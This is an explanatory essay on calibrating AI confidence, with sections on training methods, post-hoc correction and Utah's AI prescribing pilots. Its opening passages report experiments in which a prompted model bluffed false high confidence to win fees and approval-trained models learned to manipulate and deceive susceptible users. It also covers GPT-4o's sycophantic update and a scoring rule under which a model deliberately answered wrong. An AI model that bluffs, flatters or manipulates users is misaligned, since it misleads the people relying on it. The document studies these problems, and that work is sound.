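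Reputation limits an agent's lying only when the user already suspects the agent might lie. If the user trusts the agent enough to forgive a failure, a strategic agent's best policy is to claim high confidence every time. If one failure would lose the user's trust, an agent that cares enough about the next fee will claim false confidence on only some of its hard tasks.

Arghal and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, play the strategic agent, while a formula played the user. They told the model its true probability of success on each task, so a false report couldn't come from misjudging its own ability. It claimed a probability of 0.85 on 56% of the tasks where the true figure was 0.15, and almost never understated its chance on easy ones.

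In a single round, the harm from bluffing to a user who believes every report depends on how many tasks are easy for the agent. If 80% are easy, delegating to an honest agent gains her 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20 per task over doing everything herself. If the agent bluffs on 56% of hard tasks, she loses 0.20 × 0.56 × 0.45 = 0.05 of that gain. If only 20% of tasks are easy, the gain falls to 0.05 and the loss from bluffing rises to 0.20, so she would be better off without the agent.

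Arghal and colleagues did the full calculation for both rounds and every set of beliefs they tested. On average, the trusting user lost 68% of what she would have gained from an honest agent. Knowing exactly how often the agent bluffed would recover less than a third of that loss, because a report of 0.85 can come from either kind of task and she still couldn't tell which one she had.

In another test, the model answered multiple-choice maths questions and estimated its chances of being right. Outside the game, its confidence was about 10 percentage points above its accuracy, and the game's incentives widened the gap to 19 points. Of the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence, 87% were right outside the game and 74% within it.

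The 56% was measured, but the 68% combines it with a model of an ideally rational user, and no people took part. The game lasts only two rounds, so it provides little direct evidence about a relationship of many years. The prompt also told the model that it was strategic, that its report needn't match the truth and that it should maximise its fees. The experiment therefore shows what one model does when it has a motive to be hired, but doesn't show that ordinary assistants have that motive. The exact rate also depends on the prompt's wording, and with other versions the model bluffed on 62% to 86% of hard tasks.

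### Approval as the next reward

Training on users' approval could give an assistant a similar incentive without anyone intending it. Suppose the tenant reads "You have ten days", finds it clear and clicks thumbs-up. A week later the court rejects his appeal, but the approval is already in the developer's data. In the bluffing formula, an error counts as uncaught if it is discovered only after the rating, so the confident answer still scores higher.

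Repeated training can also amplify a preference that has little effect in one round. Suppose users prefer the confident version of an answer 55% of the time, and the drift penalty is strong (β = 1). If the model starts out giving confident answers half the time, one round of training to the optimum raises that share to 55%. If each later round starts from the previous round's model and users' preferences stay the same, the odds of a confident answer grow by the same factor each time, and the share reaches 73% after five rounds and 88% after ten. A developer who starts from the base model each time would avoid this compounding.

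Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to win approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. A developer who tested such a model on 100 random users would have a 13% chance of including no susceptible ones. The users were simulated, and the researchers chose settings in which feedback was open to manipulation, so the results don't show how often models manipulate users in real products.

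On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, the new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. In its first statement,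 quoted on software developer Simon Willison's blog (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The trial with users couldn't have corrected the training signal, because it measured much the same thing. OpenAI lists ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns as examples of what such trials record, and none of these shows whether the advice turned out well. The failure was at least easy to notice, because it was flattery, and OpenAI reacted within days. Nobody would have noticed a confidently stated but wrong eviction deadline just by reading the conversation.

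The evidence for this loop is uneven. Experiments such as Fregosi and colleagues' have measured the first link, people's preference for confident advice. Williams and Carroll measured what training on approval can do, though with simulated users. OpenAI used approval ratings and released a more sycophantic version of GPT-4o, but it changed several things at once, and its account of the cause is its own judgment. The last link, that users of an assistant trained this way delegate more and lose more over time, is an inference from the calculations. Measuring it would require following the same users through several versions of a model and recording how their decisions turned out.

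## Training methods that reward accurate confidence

When a tenant gives a thumbs-up to an answer that confidently states the wrong deadline, training on that rating rewards the model for sounding sure. Developers can instead ask the model for a probability with each answer and base the reward on how well that probability matches whether the answer is correct. They can also leave the model unchanged and correct its probabilities afterwards. Both approaches work worst on questions whose answers nobody has checked.

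### Correcting the reward model's scores

Leng and colleagues, who found that reward models favour high confidence on good and bad answers alike, proposed two corrections to PPO. In PPO-M, they change the reward model. They take pairs of answers that people have already ranked, attach a random high or low confidence score to each answer, and train the reward model further on this loss:

−ln σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − ln σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

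The loss falls when the reward model prefers high confidence on the chosen answer and low confidence on the rejected one.

In PPO-C, they keep the old reward model and adjust its output. Software removes the confidence score from the response, so the reward model scores only the answer, which gives r̂. With Δ for the running average of recent scores and s for the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the final reward is

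r = r̂ + w(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5)

Leng and colleagues set w to 2, which simplifies the formula to r = Δ + 2s(r̂ − Δ). Stating a confidence is then like betting that the answer will beat the average. A model that states 0 gets the average reward whatever it answers, while stating 1 doubles its gain or loss relative to the average.

Both methods use ordinary preference data and need no answer key, but neither rewards a model for stating the true probability that its answer is right. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of scoring one point above average and a 40% chance of scoring one point below. Its expected reward under PPO-C is Δ + 0.4s, which is highest at s = 1, so the model maximises its reward by claiming certainty. PPO-M also only contrasts high confidence scores with low ones. Both methods rely on judgments of which answers are better, so a reward model that fails to detect a wrong eviction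 deadline will still reward high confidence in it.

Leng and colleagues report that, on the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K, PPO-M lowered Llama3-8B's expected calibration error (ECE) by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points, from 74.3% to 77.0%. The accuracy gain is relative to a PPO run that also prompted for confidence scores but kept the uncorrected reward model. PPO-C reached an ECE of 0.155, compared with 0.257 for standard PPO.

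The improvement came more from lower confidence overall than from better recognition of errors. When the model answered CommonsenseQA questions immediately, PPO-C cut the ECE from 0.17 to 0.05, but the AUROC stayed at 0.58. When the model had to answer the maths problems without reasoning first, it was right 10% of the time and its ECE was still 0.80.

These 2024 experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Much of the later research uses questions with an answer key, where training can compare confidence with correctness directly.

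### Paying for the true probability

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers, and then states a probability q that the answer is right. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = y − (q − y)²

This is the usual RLVR reward minus the squared error from the Brier score. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

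p(1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

As with the Brier score alone, the model does best by reporting its confidence honestly, which here earns p² on average. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing its most likely answer. Suppose it gives "ten days" a 70% chance and "five days" 30%. Answering "ten days" with 0.7 confidence earns 0.49 on average, and answering "five days" with 0.3 confidence earns 0.09. Claiming certainty about "ten days" earns only 0.40.

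Without the reward for correctness, a model could score perfectly by giving answers it knows are wrong and stating zero confidence in them. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the squared error alone, its accuracy fell to zero.

The choice of scoring rule matters too. The logarithmic score is also proper, and it would add ln q to the reward for a right answer and ln(1 − q) to the reward for a wrong one. An honest answer would then earn

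p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

At p = 0.5, the expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while an answer the model knows is wrong earns 0 at zero confidence. The model therefore gets a higher expected reward by deliberately answering wrong whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Raising the reward for a right answer from 1 to 5 lowers that threshold to about 2%, but no finite reward removes the problem, because the logarithmic penalty is unbounded.

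Damani and colleagues showed this in a guessing game with five options and little information. A model trained with the logarithmic score almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence, so its accuracy was 0% and its ECE was a perfect 0. A model trained with the squared error was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, the logarithmic version didn't fail this way and was only slightly worse than standard RLCR. They think the risk depends on the data and the size of the model.

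*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) connects the RLCR reward with the decision threshold. Suppose software passes on an answer only if q is at least a user's threshold t, and scores it y − t. This is the familiar payoff divided by 1 + λ. Adding up the scores for every possible threshold gives

∫₀^q (y − t) dt = qy − q²/2

The RLCR reward is twice this amount, so RLCR trains a model as if the user's threshold were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

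That is a poor match for the tenant, because thresholds above 0.99 make up only 1% of the range. Suppose a model states 0.99 when the true chance is 0.95. RLCR deducts 0.04², or 0.0016, from its expected reward. A user with an error penalty of λ = 50 has a threshold of 0.980, so he acts on the answer and loses 1.55 per decision on average. The logarithmic score is riskier in training, but it would deduct 0.041 for the same overconfidence, about 26 times as much as RLCR.

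### RLCR on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, many with the relevant paragraphs missing. They also tested it on six other question sets, including trivia, science and maths. In the next table, the classifier is a second model that estimates whether the RLVR model's answers are right.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: ECE | Other sets: AUROC |
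|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR and a classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The RLVR model's stated confidence was near certainty on almost every question. RLCR nearly matched its accuracy on HotpotQA and removed most of the overconfidence. The reward improved calibration more than the extra reasoning about uncertainty did. Prompting the RLVR model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only to 0.34, while the RLCR model reached 0.09 without that reasoning.

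*Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, a news article from MIT EECS, reports that calibration error fell by up to 90%. This fits the HotpotQA result, but on the unfamiliar sets the reduction was 54%, and the remaining ECE of 0.21 is still large. If all of it were overconfidence, a user with λ = 20 would lose about 4.4 per decision. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that errors on new subjects are often high, and that the model may be very confident in several contradictory answers. The gain also varied between models. On HotpotQA, using RLCR instead of RLVR lowered the ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

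The proof identifies the best possible policy but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) likewise says that RLCR supplies the correct incentive but doesn't guarantee calibration. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), researchers tried a similar reward on Qwen3-14B. After 437 training steps, the model still stated an average confidence of about 0.92, while its accuracy moved between 0.69 and 0.81. The researchers had tuned these runs only lightly, so the failure may not be typical. Supervised training of the same starting model on confidence estimates drawn from its internal activations produced an ECE of 0.031.

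One explanation, from *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), is that reinforcement learning can only learn from confidence values the model already produces. If every sampled answer to a question states a confidence of 0.92, right answers receive a reward of 0.99 and wrong ones −0.85. Training then reinforces the right answers, but it has no example of lower confidence to reinforce. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that, for an overconfident model whose confidence tends to be higher on right answers, a step towards accuracy conflicts with a step towards calibration. This is compatible with Damani and colleagues' theorem, since two goals can share an optimum and still conflict during training.

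Researchers have since extended RLCR. *RL-ARC* (2026) also has the model state how confident it is in its reasoning. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to give several answers, each with its own probability. The tenant would find "ten days, 60%; five days, 30%" more useful than "ten days, 60%", because he would learn that he might have to file this week. On a medical test, this model's sets of three diagnoses contained 0.77 correct ones on average, compared with 0.65 when the researchers sampled a single-answer model three times. But the multi-answer model's first choice was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

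These methods don't directly give an agent a reliable estimate of whether a 20-step job will succeed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) notes that existing methods of this kind train confidence in a single output, not in the result of a long task.

### Models that choose between fixed options

Many companies use language models to choose between a few options, such as blocking or allowing a message. Their software can then measure the model's confidence from the token probability of the chosen option, without asking the model to state it. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training models for such work. In supervised tuning, the model learns to produce the correct option immediately, while in RLVR it reasons first and earns a reward if its final choice is correct.

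They trained three Qwen3 models on 500 examples of each task and also tested them on a related dataset not used in training. The table gives the accuracy and ECE of the largest model, Qwen3-8B, with results for their own method in the last column.

| Test | Before tuning | Supervised | RLVR | RLVR with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 80.5%, 0.168 | 81.3%, 0.060 | 83.8%, 0.148 | 82.4%, 0.106 |
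| OpenBookQA (not in training) | 91.6%, 0.072 | 91.8%, 0.043 | 94.4%, 0.049 | 95.6%, 0.018 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 81.8%, 0.173 | 88.1%, 0.039 | 88.8%, 0.107 | 88.5%, 0.071 |
| XSTest moderation (not in training) | 83.6%, 0.155 | 86.8%, 0.068 | 86.2%, 0.135 | 88.7%, 0.064 |

RLVR was usually more accurate, but supervised tuning gave better calibration on all four tests. The supervised training covered only the final choice, which may explain why it didn't harm calibration as instruction tuning did in Zhu and colleagues' study. Its loss is the logarithmic score, which is safe here because the model must assign a probability to the correct option and can't avoid the penalty by picking a wrong one.

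To find the source of RLVR's overconfidence, Yaldiz and colleagues then sampled 64 responses to each question from the untuned models. In 95% to 99.9% of these responses, the final choice had a probability above 0.99. So RLVR had almost no cautious responses to reinforce, much as in the stalled RLCR runs.

In another experiment, researchers replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from a different question that led to a different choice. The model switched to the new choice in 92% to 100% of cases and still gave it a probability close to 1. The final token's probability therefore shows how clearly the reasoning points to an option, not how likely that option is to be right. A company that used a threshold on this probability to decide which answers to accept would accept nearly all of them.

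To fix this, they still train the reasoning with RLVR but give the final token its own loss. The target is a probability of 1 for the chosen option if it is right, and an equal probability for every option if it is wrong. As the table shows, this kept most of RLVR's accuracy and reduced its overconfidence.

The targets themselves leave some overconfidence, however. With C options and a true chance p of being right, the average target for the chosen option is

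p + (1 − p)/C

In a choice between "safe" and "unsafe", the formula sets a confidence target of 90% for a decision that is right 80% of the time. At the 88.5% accuracy in the OpenAI Moderation test, it implies average overconfidence of 5.8 points, not far from the measured expected calibration error (ECE) of 7.1 points. A company with a high threshold would still have to correct the probabilities afterwards. Yaldiz and colleagues tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters, and their method doesn't apply directly to open-ended answers.

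### Correcting confidence without retraining

Temperature scaling, which Kadavath and colleagues used on an early RLHF model, is the cheapest correction. The developer chooses the temperature T that best fits a sample of questions with known answers. Platt scaling also adds a constant b, which can shift all the probabilities up or down, so a confidence c becomes

σ(ln(c / (1 − c)) / T + b)

Neither method changes the order of the answers as long as T is positive, so if a model's confidence didn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones before, it still won't afterwards.

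The correction also holds only for questions like those in the sample. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that on unfamiliar data, the correction removed only part of the overconfidence of a Mistral-7B model trained with DPO. A developer can recalibrate with new labels when the data changes, and *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing* (2026) did this with 625 labelled posts from Reddit and 286 from Twitter. But the classifiers had also become worse at distinguishing mental health conditions on the new platforms, and retraining helped with that much more than a new temperature did.

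Rare errors are even harder to detect. If a model makes one mistake in 1,000 answers, a sample of 286 has a 75% chance of containing none. To support a threshold of 0.999 with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 3,000 checked answers without a single error. A low ECE doesn't solve this problem, because a model can achieve one by giving every case the same probability, as *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) also warns. If one in 1,000 payments were fraudulent, a detector that gave every payment a 0.1% chance of fraud would have an ECE of zero but couldn't tell fraudulent payments from legitimate ones.

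Some questions have no single right answer to put in the sample. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) found that fitting the temperature to one official answer per question left models miscalibrated on questions where people disagreed. The models were small, with at most 340 million parameters. The same problem would arise if the tenant asked whether to settle with his landlord.

Agreement between repeated answers to the same question can provide a confidence score without an answer key. Tian and colleagues also measured this agreement, and *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) turns it into probabilities. When the method was tested in languages other than those used to set it up, its ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. Its formal guarantee no longer applies after such a change, but the results held up fairly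 well.

Checking whether sampled answers agree doesn't reveal an error when a model makes the same mistake every time, as GPT-6.2 Astra usually did on the questions it failed in Kelly and colleagues' tests. Sampling also multiplies the computation needed for each answer and requires a way to decide whether two answers match, which is easy for a date but hard for a page of advice.

For longer answers, one number is also too coarse. The tenant's reply might contain a deadline, a court address and a filing fee, and a confidence of 0.7 in the whole reply doesn't tell him which to check. Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, give each claim its own score. One model splits the reply into claims of at most 15 words, and another checks each claim. The software then calculates

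confidence = α × (share of sampled replies containing the claim) + (1 − α) × (checker's score)

and corrects the result with temperature or Platt scaling. The method needs only the model's text, so it works on closed models, but a typical query takes about six calls instead of one. Both α and the final correction need questions with known answers.

The results were mixed. For GPT-4o on TriviaQA, the claim-level ECE was 0.006, compared with 0.096 for plain temperature scaling. But temperature scaling had the better Brier score (0.165 against 0.208) and AUROC (0.765 against 0.623), so the claim-level scores matched accuracy well on average but were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. For all three smaller open models, plain temperature scaling had the lower ECE on TriviaQA.

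On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, GPT-4o's claim-level ECE rose to 0.412, compared with 0.118 for temperature scaling. The model stated the misconceptions fluently, and the pipeline passed on its confidence. A method that has one model cross-examine another reached 0.112 but used about ten calls per question. Abbasli and colleagues conclude that confidence signals alone aren't enough on such questions and recommend cross-examination or looking up evidence. Looking up the state's statute would help the tenant far more than repeatedly asking the same model.

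### Use in released models

At least one company sells a model that it says it trained for calibration. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, Almeida (2026) announced Jev, which his company, TypeSafe AI, released in early access on September 14, 2026. Jev takes in a document or message and, instead of writing text, returns a decision from a fixed set, with probabilities that other software can use. Almeida, who worked on instruction-following models at OpenAI, calls the training method reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions.

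TypeSafe hasn't published the details, according to *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), which describes an open imitation. The imitation picks option a with its stated probability p_a and pays c_a − p_a, where c_a is 1 if the option was right and 0 if not. The average training step is then

Σ p_a (c_a − p_a) ∇ln p_a = Σ (c_a − p_a) ∇p_a = −½ ∇ Σ (c_a − p_a)²

which moves the probabilities in the direction that lowers the Brier score. It needs to know only whether the chosen option was right. This suits a company that routes a complaint to one department and finds out whether that department could handle it, but never learns which of the others could have.

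*Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) reports an outside test in which Jev sorted customers' messages into 77 categories. Answers assigned a probability of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, and those assigned 0.6 to 0.7 were right 44% of the time. Fitting a temperature to just 50 labelled messages cut the calibration error by a third. The test comes from a company blog and covers one task, but the overconfidence is large enough to matter. At λ = 100, a user who acted on every answer assigned 1.0 would lose about 1.5 per decision. Jev can choose the wrong option with complete confidence, even though Almeida writes that it "can't hallucinate" because it produces no free text.

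There is much less public evidence about general chat assistants, whose developers rarely publish calibration figures. A developer may use RLCR or a similar method without announcing it, but customers need those figures to tell whether the model's "90% sure" is more accurate than its predecessor's.

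## Which consequential decisions can be delegated

Delegating a decision means that the model makes it or carries it out, and nobody decides it again before it takes effect. A model can be calibrated well enough for one decision but not for another, because the consequences of a mistake differ. A tenant who acts on a wrong date from a model may lose his home, while someone whose assistant orders the wrong kettle can return it.

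### What people already hand over

Someone who asks an assistant about an eviction deadline delegates the decision only if he acts on the answer without checking it. Surveys of trust and counts of messages about law or health can't show how often that happens. A service that carries out the decision for the user leaves a clearer record of delegation.

Since January 2026, Utah has let an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, including ones for blood pressure, diabetes and asthma. The patient answers some questions and pays $4. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the service received 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them.

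Some people will therefore delegate a medical decision if a service offers to take it, but the numbers are small, and about three-quarters of the requests did not end with the AI. The rules explain part of this. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report three months into the pilot, notes that a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every renewal. The patients were also requesting a drug that a doctor had already chosen, so they were delegating less than a diagnosis. Utah's count does not cover purchases, investments or legal questions, where people can act on an assistant's answer without leaving any record.

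### Four properties of a decision

The cost of an error sets the penalty λ. Being able to reverse the error lowers the penalty, but only if someone notices in time, so reversibility depends on fast and clear feedback. Let v be the share of errors that come to light in time, c the cost of reversing one, and λ the cost of one that stands. The average penalty is then

v × c + (1 − v) × λ

Suppose an agent orders a $40 kettle. Being stuck with a bad kettle does eight times as much harm as a good order does good. Returning it takes about as much effort as a good order saves (c = 1), and the buyer notices 90% of bad orders before the return period ends. The average penalty for a bad order is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.7, which lowers the decision threshold from 0.89 to 0.63.

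For a skin cream, suppose the penalty is 5 for stopping after some irritation and 500 for a serious reaction that nobody catches, and v is again 0.9. The average penalty is then 54.5, of which 50 comes from the one error in ten that nobody catches, and the threshold is 0.982. For the tenant, v is close to zero because the court tells him clearly about the mistake, but only after the deadline.

The fourth property is that there are enough past cases to measure the model's calibration. These cases have to resemble the new one and have known outcomes. Without them, nobody can tell whether the model meets the threshold.

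| | Returnable purchase | Acne prescription | Rare emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error | Small | Usually small, occasionally serious | Possibly death |
| Reversible? | Yes, for a few weeks | Mostly, if the patient stops in time | Often not |
| Feedback | Clear, within days | Takes weeks, and acne also changes by itself | Often too late |
| Past cases | Plenty | Plenty for common results, few for rare harms | Few |

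The purchase meets all four conditions, and a spending limit would keep it that way. The prescription meets them in part. The emergency meets none, and an accuracy figure is most misleading there. Suppose that one in 1,000 people who ask about chest discomfort after a meal needs an ambulance. A model that told everyone to wait until morning would be right 99.9% of the time, and a test on 500 such people would have a 61% chance of including nobody who needed an ambulance.

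In an emergency, calling an unnecessary ambulance does far less harm than failing to call one that is needed. A model could therefore reasonably have the authority to tell someone to call an ambulance, but it should not have the authority to decide that a worrying symptom can wait. Many decisions can be divided this way, and a developer can delegate the part where mistakes do little harm.

### Utah's acne pilot

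On October 5, 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health starts new prescriptions for acne. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the pilot is limited to adults without severe acne and to topical treatments, and that the system can only choose from treatment pathways that doctors approved in advance. These limits reduce the harm an error could do, even before the system's error rate is known.

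The system's authority then widens in three stages, according to the company's description quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). In the first stage, two doctors independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second, which covers up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews every case afterwards. In the third, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. ASCO AI in Oncology reports weekly sampling instead. Moving up a stage requires 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

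How much can 100 or 500 patients reveal about a rare harm? If each patient has a chance r of serious harm, the chance of seeing none among n patients is (1 − r)^n. The largest r that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time solves

(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so r ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. No harm in 100 cases is compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 3%, and no harm in 500 with up to about 0.6%. A decision with penalty λ needs an error rate of at most 1/(1 + λ), so n clean cases can support a penalty of up to about n/3 − 1. The table applies this rule to both Utah pilots. Doctronic's doctors review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescription goes out, and the next 1,000 afterwards.

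| Cases without a serious harm | Harm rate could still be | Largest penalty supported | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 harm at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, first stage) | 3% | 32 | 10% |
| 250 (Doctronic, one group, first review) | 1.2% | 82 | 22% |
| 500 (Nolla, first two stages) | 0.6% | 166 | 39% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic, one group, both reviews) | 0.24% | 416 | 71% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 999 | 95% |

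Even these figures make the evidence from the Nolla pilot look stronger than it is. During the first stage, doctors can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient, so a clean record shows that the AI and two doctors are safe together. Only the second stage tests the AI's decisions without that protection. If that stage has 400 patients, the limit is 0.75%. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that it covers roughly the next 500 patients, which would restore the limit to 0.6%.

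The rule also treats patients as interchangeable. A system that reads photographs of faces might do worse on dark skin, and if 50 of the 500 patients had dark skin, finding no harm among them would still be compatible with a harm rate of up to about 6% for that group. The first two stages may also last only four and eight weeks, in which case a harm that takes six months to appear won't count against the system at either gate.

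Agreement with doctors is much quicker to measure, because every case counts towards it. After 100 patients, though, the estimate is still rough. A system that doctors would agree with 92% of the time in the long run has an 18% chance of reaching 95% in its first 100 cases. Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, and the company says clinicians agree with its recommendations more than 96% of the time. Such tests can show that a doctor would have chosen the same cream, but they can't replace following patients who used it.

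The numbers are still fairly reassuring for mild acne. Most errors mean a few weeks on the wrong cream, patients check in weekly and can message a doctor at any time, and serious reactions to topical treatments should be rare. The same three stages would be far too short for a drug where a mistake is 1,000 times as bad as a delay. Fadul told KSL that he hopes to extend the programme to patients as young as 13, and that Nolla is exploring birth control. Each extension would need its own count of cases, because 500 cases of acne in adults are no evidence about teenagers or birth control.

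### Comparing the model with the person it replaces

The threshold λ/(1 + λ) assumes that the alternative to the model is safe, which is often false. Doctors, clerks and investors make mistakes, and people, like models, are overconfident on hard questions. A standard no human could meet would exclude a system that does less harm than the people now doing the job. A dermatologist whose prescriptions seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would have a 39% chance of failing Nolla's no-harm test over 500 patients.

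Suppose that someone has to decide, so abstaining isn't possible. Let p_m be the model's chance of being right, p_h the person's, and k the cost of using the person, including fees and delay. Delegating is better when

p_m(1 + λ) − λ > p_h(1 + λ) − λ − k, or p_m > p_h − k/(1 + λ)

With λ = 20, a doctor who is right 93% of the time and k = 0.5, the model needs to be right only 90.6% of the time. The ordinary threshold is 95.2%, which the doctor would not meet either. Delay can be harmful in itself. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* (2026) notes that slow renewals are an important reason why patients interrupt long-term treatment. For a patient who can't reach a doctor, the alternative to the model may be no clinician at all.

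This is a good argument, and for ordinary stakes I think it wins.

At λ = 1,000, however, the allowance for cost and delay falls to 0.0005, so the model has to be almost as accurate as the person, and someone has to have measured the accuracy of both.

Forecasting offers the best measurements, because the outcome of every question eventually becomes known. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction. In Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the humans were ahead by 0.017 on the Brier score, which equals the average penalty for misstating every true probability by 13 percentage points. By July 2026 the gap had likely closed, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

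Good Judgment, the superforecasters' own company, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast* because the human scores come from a single round in 2024. The institute agrees that its extrapolation from those scores grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for fall 2026. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked the questions on which forecasters received a market price. Of 527 forecasters, human and AI, none reliably beat that price, and 442 did worse. The two that came closest were an AI system and the superforecasters' median. This is consistent with rough parity between AI and superforecasters, but it also suggests that much of the accuracy came from the market.

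An earlier system scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111, but on questions that had already resolved. *AI forecasting in 2026* argues that such tests haven't ruled out leaked answers or chance. The leading systems are also not always the assistants people use. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that on the forecasting site Metaculus, as of May 2026, off-the-shelf models were approaching the combined forecast of the site's users but were still well below its professionals. Those results don't include software built around a model for forecasting.

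Few people consult a superforecaster before a decision, so a model can be an improvement without matching one. But the Brier score barely penalises slight overconfidence near certainty, so a good score doesn't show that a system can meet a very high threshold.

Doctronic's first five months allow a clinical comparison. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a doctor. The first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and a second doctor looked at those the first had not approved. Out of 1,000 requests, that comes to:

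| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first doctor agreed | 655 |
| First doctor did not approve, second doctor did | 43 |
| Neither doctor approved | 22 |
| AI referred the case, and doctors thought it should have | 193 |
| AI referred the case unnecessarily | 87 |

The second doctor agreed with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputed cases, so some of its apparent errors were matters on which doctors differ. This supports comparing the AI with people. But the company's figure of 97% agreement counts a renewal as correct if either doctor approved it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the second doctor reviewed only the cases that the first had not approved, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The doctors also worked for Doctronic. A fairer test would mix the AI's renewals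 with ordinary doctors' renewals and have outside doctors judge them without knowing which were which.

### Missing information and accountability

Doctors who review an AI's decision may miss the same facts it does. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* notes that Doctronic's reviewers judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. When they disagreed with the AI, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. If a patient forgets to mention a new drug, the AI and the reviewer can agree on the wrong decision.

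Nonalgorithmic cites researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* who found no public sign that the system can see a patient's laboratory results or doctors' notes. Patients need blood tests to take some drugs on its list safely, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid. The researchers write that "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Utah again defends the system by comparing it with ordinary practice. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighs the benefits of health records against the information clinicians routinely have when they renew prescriptions. Doctors sometimes renew with an incomplete record, but a doctor who knows the patient may notice that something has changed. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) lists what such a judgment can involve, including overdue tests, new side effects and interactions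 with newly added drugs.

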